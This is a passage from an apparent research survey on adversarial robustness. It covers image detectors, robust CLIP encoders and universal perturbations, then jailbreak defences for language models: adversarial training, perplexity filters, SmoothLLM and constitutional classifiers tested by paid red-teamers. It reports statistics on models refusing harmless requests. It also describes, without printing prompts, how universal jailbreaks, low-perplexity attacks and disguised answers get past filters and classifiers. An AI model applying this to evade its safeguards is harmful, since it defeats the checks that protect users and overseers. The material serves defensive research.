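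Computing $r$ requires the correct label, which nobody knows when the system is in use. Pang and colleagues therefore train an additional part of the network to correct the confidence so that it approximates $r$, and call the result rectified confidence. It separates right answers from wrong ones only as far as the estimate is accurate, and an attacker can try to corrupt the estimate as well as the label. Tramèr's theorem limits how accurate the estimate can be. If it stayed exact under attack, the system would reject every mistake, and one could turn it into a robust classifier at half the distance.

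Pang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including against attacks designed to defeat it, and on CIFAR-10 images with ordinary corruptions. They report that it improved robustness with several forms of adversarial training and took little extra computation. The most plausible interpretation is that rejection further improves a classifier that is already robust. A threshold of one half would reject more images on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, because a robust model is often less than 50% confident when choosing among a hundred labels.

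The theorem gives a quick check on the newer detectors from the previous two sections. Their developers tested all of them against informed attackers except the margin detector, whose figure comes from ordinary PGD. The next table uses the published rates to estimate robust accuracy with detection. The estimates assume a clean error rate of 5% for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, 13% for one adversarially trained at 8/255 and 8% for one adversarially trained at a Euclidean length of 0.5. The estimates could easily be off by several points.

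| System | Distance | Estimated accuracy with detection (%) | Best classifier at half the distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 16/255 | 84 | 73.7 |
| Verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far | 8/255 | 33 | at least 79 |
| Detector of Yun and colleagues, adversarially trained classifier | 8/255 | 76 | at least 79 |
| Margin detector of Zhang and colleagues, adversarially trained classifier | length 0.5 | 59 | at least 85.0 |

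RADAR fails the check because, unless its classifier mislabels more than 15% of clean pictures, its results imply a classifier better than any on RobustBench. Its published results already showed signs of weak attacks, and the theorem is a second reason to suspect them. The verifier's figure is so far below the limit that the theorem gives no reason to doubt it. The result of Yun and colleagues is possible but surprising, because it nearly matches what a much larger classifier achieved at half the distance. A further attack on their system would be more informative than another new detector.

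### The cost of false alarms

Robust accuracy with detection treats a false alarm as one error among others, but most alarms are false when attacks are rare, as the earlier example with one attack in 10,000 pictures showed. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is attacked, and the detector catches a share $t$ of attacks and flags a share $f$ of clean inputs, then the share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

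If one input in 1,000 is attacked, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 10% of clean inputs is right in only about 0.9% of its alarms. Combined with a classifier that misclassifies 5% of clean inputs, the same detector would have a robust accuracy with detection of at least 75%, as high as the claim by Miller and colleagues that looked implausibly high.

Raising the detection rate barely helps, because even if the detector caught every attack, only 1% of its alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at a detection rate of 90%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one clean input in 1,100. The detectors above typically have thresholds set for a false alarm rate of 5%.

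Whether this is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person checks each flagged picture, the detector with 10% false alarms requires 112 checks for every attack caught. A border control post might accept that workload, but a photo-sharing service could not. At the same 10% rate, a detector on a car camera that records 30 frames a second would raise three false alarms a second, and the car can't stop for each of them. An attacker could also send pictures that are meant to be caught, until the operators raise the threshold or stop checking.

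Adversarial training also makes a classifier mislabel more clean inputs. For the 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10, Bunzel found that robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Unlike a false alarm, a wrong label gives the operator no sign that something may be wrong. A system that adds a detector to an adversarially trained classifier makes both kinds of error, so its developers should report the share of clean inputs that it both accepts and labels correctly.

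## Universal attacks and input detection in language and vision-language models

The findings on universal perturbations carry over fairly well to pictures in vision-language models, but only partly to text. Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words, and most of them process the picture with a network much like an image classifier. Language models read only text, which has no pixels for an attacker to change slightly.

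### Making an image encoder robust

CLIP, a model released by OpenAI in 2021, has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training brings the embeddings of pictures and their captions close together. To classify a picture, a user embeds a sentence such as "a photo of a cat" for every label and picks the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo reuse CLIP's image encoder without changing it, so attacking or repairing the encoder can affect all of them.

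Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, compared two ways to train the encoder adversarially. The older method, TeCoA, treats CLIP as an ImageNet classifier and trains it against PGD with the correct labels. This protects the ImageNet labels but can distort the embeddings of everything else. The cosine also ignores an embedding's length, which vision-language models do use. Their own method, FARE, needs no labels. With $\phi_0$ for the original encoder, it minimises

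$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

When this is small, an attacked image gets almost the same embedding as the original encoder gave the clean version. Clean images keep their old embeddings, so the attached language model needs no retraining. Two passes through ImageNet took about 0.2% of the computation used in CLIP's original training.

The table gives average accuracy on 13 datasets that were not used in this extra training. The attacks had full access to each encoder and computed a separate perturbation for each image.

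| Encoder and training budget | Clean (%) | Attacked, 2/255 (%) | Attacked, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

Later methods try to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. *Sim-CLIP* (2024) aligns the embeddings of clean and attacked images using cosine similarity, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses richer text descriptions to generate the training attacks. Both report better results than earlier robust encoders. *T-VSS* (2026) criticises training-time defences because they typically need labelled data and compute-intensive retraining, though this criticism applies less to FARE than to most. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends the training to CLIP's text encoder, but it trains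 the two encoders separately and does not study attacks that change the image and text together.

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that random noise moves the embeddings of clean pictures much less after adversarial fine-tuning. Someone who can read a model's embeddings could check them for signs of this training, although an encoder might be insensitive to noise for other reasons.

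### Universal perturbations against ordinary and robust encoders

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed universal perturbations on 64 public CLIP encoders and tested them on encoders outside that set. They measured success as the relative fall in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75% success. The table shows averages over eight classification datasets. The robust encoders were trained with a perturbation budget of 2/255.

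| Universal attack | Ordinary encoders (%) | FARE (%) | TeCoA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12/255 per pixel value | 75.6 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| Limited Euclidean length | 89.7 | 58.3 | 27.0 |
| Patch | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.8 |

As with image classifiers, training with a small perturbation budget for each picture gave resistance to much larger universal perturbations. A perturbation of 4/255 made for one picture cut the accuracy of the same type of FARE encoder from 67.0% to 20.5%, a relative fall of 69%. The universal perturbation, three times as large, caused a fall of 13.4%.

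Part of that difference arises because Schlarmann and colleagues attacked each robust encoder directly, whereas Huang and colleagues used perturbations made on other encoders. The 13.4% and 6.6% figures therefore show only that transferred perturbations mostly fail, as one did against an adversarially trained classifier. A universal perturbation optimised against the robust encoders could do considerably more damage.

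Adversarial training against per-pixel changes gave classifiers no protection against universal patches, so this result carries over more simply.

An attack can also be universal across text, with one altered image used alongside many written requests. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA this way, optimising an image against each encoder and then pairing it with 40 harmful requests. The table shows how many requests succeeded. The robust encoders were trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

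| Perturbation budget | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

With a robust encoder, the attack gained almost nothing up to eight times the training budget. This is better evidence than the borrowed perturbations provide, because the attacker targeted the robust encoder itself. But it comes from one attack and 40 requests. The group calls the test preliminary and warns that it may overestimate robustness. The robust encoders also did not stop the 12 to 14 requests that succeeded without any attack, because those successes depend on the language model.

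Some attacks on single images tried to make LLaVA return an exact sentence. With a budget of 4/255, they succeeded in all 150 trials with the original encoder and in none with the encoders trained at that budget. This difference was clear only when the attack ran for 10,000 steps, since 500 steps made even the original encoder look much safer. Attacks that accepted any bad caption were more successful, lowering LLaVA's captioning score with FARE from 102.4 to 40.9 on a standard dataset at the same budget.

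### Visible patterns, image changes and detection

Huang and colleagues found shapes like buildings and fragments of text in their universal perturbations, even though the attack did not target a particular label. The shapes became clearer when the researchers used more encoders to compute the perturbation, and clearer perturbations fooled more models. In classifiers, too, recognisable shapes appeared only when a perturbation had to work on many pictures. But CLIP does not treat the shapes as buildings. On pictures of food and scenes, it often chose cheese-related labels, so what a person recognises in a perturbation does not reliably predict how the model responds.

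Such regular patterns should help a detector, but the evidence on detection comes from another setting. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) uses CLIP to recognise attacked photographs of faces, where "universal" means that the detector should cover many types of attack. The detector was trained on one type of attack and tested on the others, and its performance differed by less than 2% between perturbation budgets of 5/255 and 10/255. The data contained 2,000 clean faces and 8,000 attacked ones, so accuracy alone is a weak measure, because a detector that always answered "adversarial" would be right 80% of the time. An attacker who knows about the detector would be a harder test, as was the case for the detectors attached to classifiers.

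Ordinary image processing gives weak protection. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its universal patches withstood random changes, JPEG compression and restoration by a generative model better than earlier attacks did. *LAMP* (2026) reports that a universal perturbation for models that take several images at once still succeeded 70.23% of the time against one black-box defence. Neither paper tests Metzen's claim that perturbations become more fragile after adversarial training. Testing it would require destruction rates for the same vision-language model with an ordinary and a robust encoder, which no one appears to have published.

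### Universal attacks without a distance

A universal attack on a language model is one piece of text, or one way of phrasing requests, that works across many requests. Under the usual definition, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier work, a strategy is universal if it consistently gets past a model's safeguards on most target requests in a given field. This definition sets a success rate but, unlike the one for images, no perturbation budget.

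Text has no natural perturbation budget because the number of changed words is a poor measure of the change in meaning. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. Text therefore has no counterpart to a figure such as "robust up to 8/255". Researchers instead limit things such as the length of the added text, the number of search steps or the hours a person spends on the attack. Universal risk still cannot exceed adversarial risk, because the proof only needs both attackers to choose from the same set of texts.

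Adversarial training also has a different goal for language models. An image classifier should still give the correct label after a perturbation, whereas a language model should avoid a harmful answer whatever text precedes it, so its training doesn't need to preserve the meaning of the attacked request.

### Adversarial training on text

*HarmBench* (2024), mainly a benchmark for attacks on language models, also introduced an early method of adversarial training on text, called R2D2. Its attacker is GCG, a search guided by the model's gradients. A full search took 20 minutes per text, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack texts and improves them as training goes on:

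1. Draw eight texts from the pool.
2. Improve each with five search steps against the current model.
3. Update the model to make the harmful reply less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training it on ordinary conversations.
4. Reset a fifth of the pool after every 50 updates to keep the attacks varied.

Shafahi and colleagues used the same economy for images, and here too the stored attacks may lag behind the model.

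After 500 updates, GCG succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of similar size with conventional safety training. R2D2 made its base model more robust against every attack in the benchmark, but the gain was smaller for attacks unlike GCG. The robustness of image classifiers also depended on the attack used in training. R2D2 also did best on an average of three versions of GCG, but that average can't show whether training helps more against universal text than against text made for one request, so Metzen's central comparison remains open for language models.

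The fixed refusal can teach a language model to begin by refusing without teaching it what to do if a harmful answer has already begun. Image classifiers don't have this problem, which arises because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, which don't measure whether it can recover. In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under the training attack similarly hid a weakness, although the mechanism is different.

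### Training on embeddings and internal activations

Searching through text is slow because words are discrete, so the attacker can't simply take a small step along the gradient. Continuous adversarial training perturbs the tokens' embeddings instead, and latent adversarial training perturbs activations deeper inside the model. For a request $x$, a harmful reply $y_h$ and a refusal $y_r$, the continuous attack looks for

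$$\max_{\delta}\Big[\log p_\theta(y_h\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x+\delta)\Big],$$

and training then lowers this value. If the attack raises the probability of the harmful reply to 0.2 and leaves the refusal at 0.05, the value is about 1.4. If training changes those probabilities to 0.001 and 0.9, it falls to about −6.8. The perturbed embeddings usually match no real words, so the training attacker can do things that no user could.

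Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, set the budget for $\delta$ to infinity and limit the attack only by its number of steps. They argue that earlier methods focus on the wrong part of the problem, because they train thoroughly around a fixed set of requests while simple rewordings of other requests still succeed as attacks. Metzen similarly found that training against singular perturbations did not consistently help on unseen inputs.

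To widen the coverage, the group uses a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from a harmful reply to requests that might lead to it. They generate 1,000 requests for each harmful behaviour, keep the 16 most effective, and apply continuous adversarial training to those. If the loss never exceeds $M$ in size and the generated requests differ from real ones by at most $\tau$ on average, in total variation distance, then

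$$\big|R_{\text{real}}(\theta)-R_{\text{generated}}(\theta)\big|\le 2M\tau .$$

At $\tau=0.1$, the two risks can differ by up to a fifth of $M$. The bound explains why a better generator should help, but it gives no practical guarantee because nobody can measure $\tau$ for real language. The main support comes from experiments on one Llama and one Qwen model, where Hu and colleagues report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods, including against attacks that don't use embeddings.

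*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) instead gives more weight to the attacks that the model currently handles worst. It reports much lower attack success, with about the same computation and loss of usefulness as earlier continuous methods. In both evaluations, developers tested their own defences. When developers of image detectors did this, later attacks often lowered the reported figures.

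In ordinary safety-trained models, a single direction in the activations largely determines whether the model refuses. Because this direction governs refusals for many requests, it is perhaps the closest counterpart to a universal perturbation inside a language model. Abbas and Petrova (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that latent adversarial training concentrates the representation of refusal further in Llama 2 7B. The trained model was better at resisting attacks based on other models' refusal directions, but more vulnerable to attacks based on its own, which an attacker with the weights could compute.

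### What the training costs

The adversarially trained model in *HarmBench* scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation, compared with 6.5 for another model fine-tuned from the same base. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) measures usefulness by giving the model ordinary instructions and counting how often a judge prefers its answers. Such scores show only indirectly whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

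*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 current models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. The correlation between these refusals and compliance with harmful requests was −0.03, so models that refused more harmless requests were not generally safer. The model with the highest refusal rate still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests. The audit covers models with many kinds of safety training, so it can't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

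*AdvChain* (2025) is a closer comparison for models that reason in writing before they answer. It trains models to correct themselves in the middle of a chain of reasoning, and reports far fewer refusals of harmless requests than with conventional safety training. The models' abilities changed little. On one model, accuracy rose from 92.8% to 93.4% on one mathematics test and fell from 51.3% to 49.3% on a harder one. The drop in refusals suggests that adversarial training does not have to make models refuse harmless requests. However, the method trains on flawed reasoning instead of searching for a worst-case perturbation, so the result may not hold for R2D2 or for training on embeddings.

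### Filters for improbable text

Automated searches often produce strings of words that no person would write. A perplexity filter detects them with a language model that assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it:

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

The filter rejects the text if its perplexity is above a threshold. A long, natural request can hide a short, improbable addition. Suppose 80 ordinary tokens have an average negative log probability of 3 and 20 added tokens average 8. The overall average is 4, which gives a perplexity of 55, not far above the perplexity of 20 for the ordinary part alone. A windowed filter computes perplexity over every ten consecutive tokens, which gives almost 3,000 within the addition.

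*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both filters against an attacker who also tried to keep the text probable. The attacker almost always got past the plain filter, but got past the windowed filter only 17% to 32% of the time, depending on the length of the added text. Even the windowed filter detects improbable text, which the search algorithm tends to produce. An attack phrased in normal language lacks this trace, just as some image attacks lacked the traces that a detector had relied on.

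False alarms are also a problem. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. The filter needs little extra computation because the model already computes these probabilities, but its errors would especially affect programmers and scientists. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey, reports that perplexity alone can produce many false alarms.

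The survey also describes SmoothLLM, a defense that makes random changes to the request, much as blurring alters a picture. Attack text from automated searches often stops working after a few characters change, and SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%. For images, the odds test showed that such fragility can disappear quickly once an attacker plans for it. No one seems to have tested whether adversarial training makes attack text more fragile, as Metzen found for perturbations.

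### Classifiers that read requests and answers

A separate classifier can detect harmful content instead of traces of an attack. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). A language model generates training examples from written rules about what is permitted, and developers use the examples to train one classifier on requests and another on answers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, the original system refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23%.

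Their 2026 system replaces the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless without the question. To save computation, a linear probe checks everything first. At each token $t$, it computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's hidden activations $h_t$, and training averages the result over 16 tokens,

$$\bar z_t=\frac1{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\big(w\cdot h_{t-k}+b\big),$$

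so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. Only exchanges with a high score, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to a larger classifier, and the final score combines both. Metzen and colleagues' detector also read hidden activations, but it learned to recognise perturbations, whereas the probe learns to recognise harmful content.

People paid to find universal attacks tested four versions. Each attack had to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table counts the attacks that obtained more than five answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

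| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused (%) | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073 | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

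The saving in computation is clear, but the ranking by robustness is less certain. At the third system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 failures on average, and one or none about half the time, so the last system may not be more robust than the two before it. The questions, payments and guarded models also varied between tests. Paid testers found no attack that got the third system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the payment scheme found universal attacks on it with substantial effort and automated tools.

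The low refusal rate is the more remarkable result. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million exchanges, some of them justified. The image detectors described earlier usually had thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate, which would mean 50,000 false alarms in a million exchanges. The classifier's narrow subject helps, since few ordinary conversations come near it. A classifier for all harmful content would probably make more mistakes.

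Content classifiers also benefit because an attacker seeking dangerous instructions needs a detailed and correct answer, which the classifier can recognise, whereas someone attacking an image classifier needs only a wrong label. Disguising the answer can also make the model less accurate. Two attacks that evaded the older system reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. This loss limits the attacker much as a perturbation budget does, but it varies widely between attacks, and a better disguise may reduce accuracy less.

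These results apply to attackers who know that classifiers exist but don't have their weights, which Carlini and Wagner would call limited knowledge. The equivalence of robust detection and robust classification can't be used to check the claims, because it holds only when a distance limits how far the attacker can change an input. Cunningham and colleagues leave for future work training the guarded model itself to resist disguised requests. Until someone tests the two defences together, it will remain unknown whether attacks that still work on a language model after adversarial training are easier or harder for a classifier to catch.
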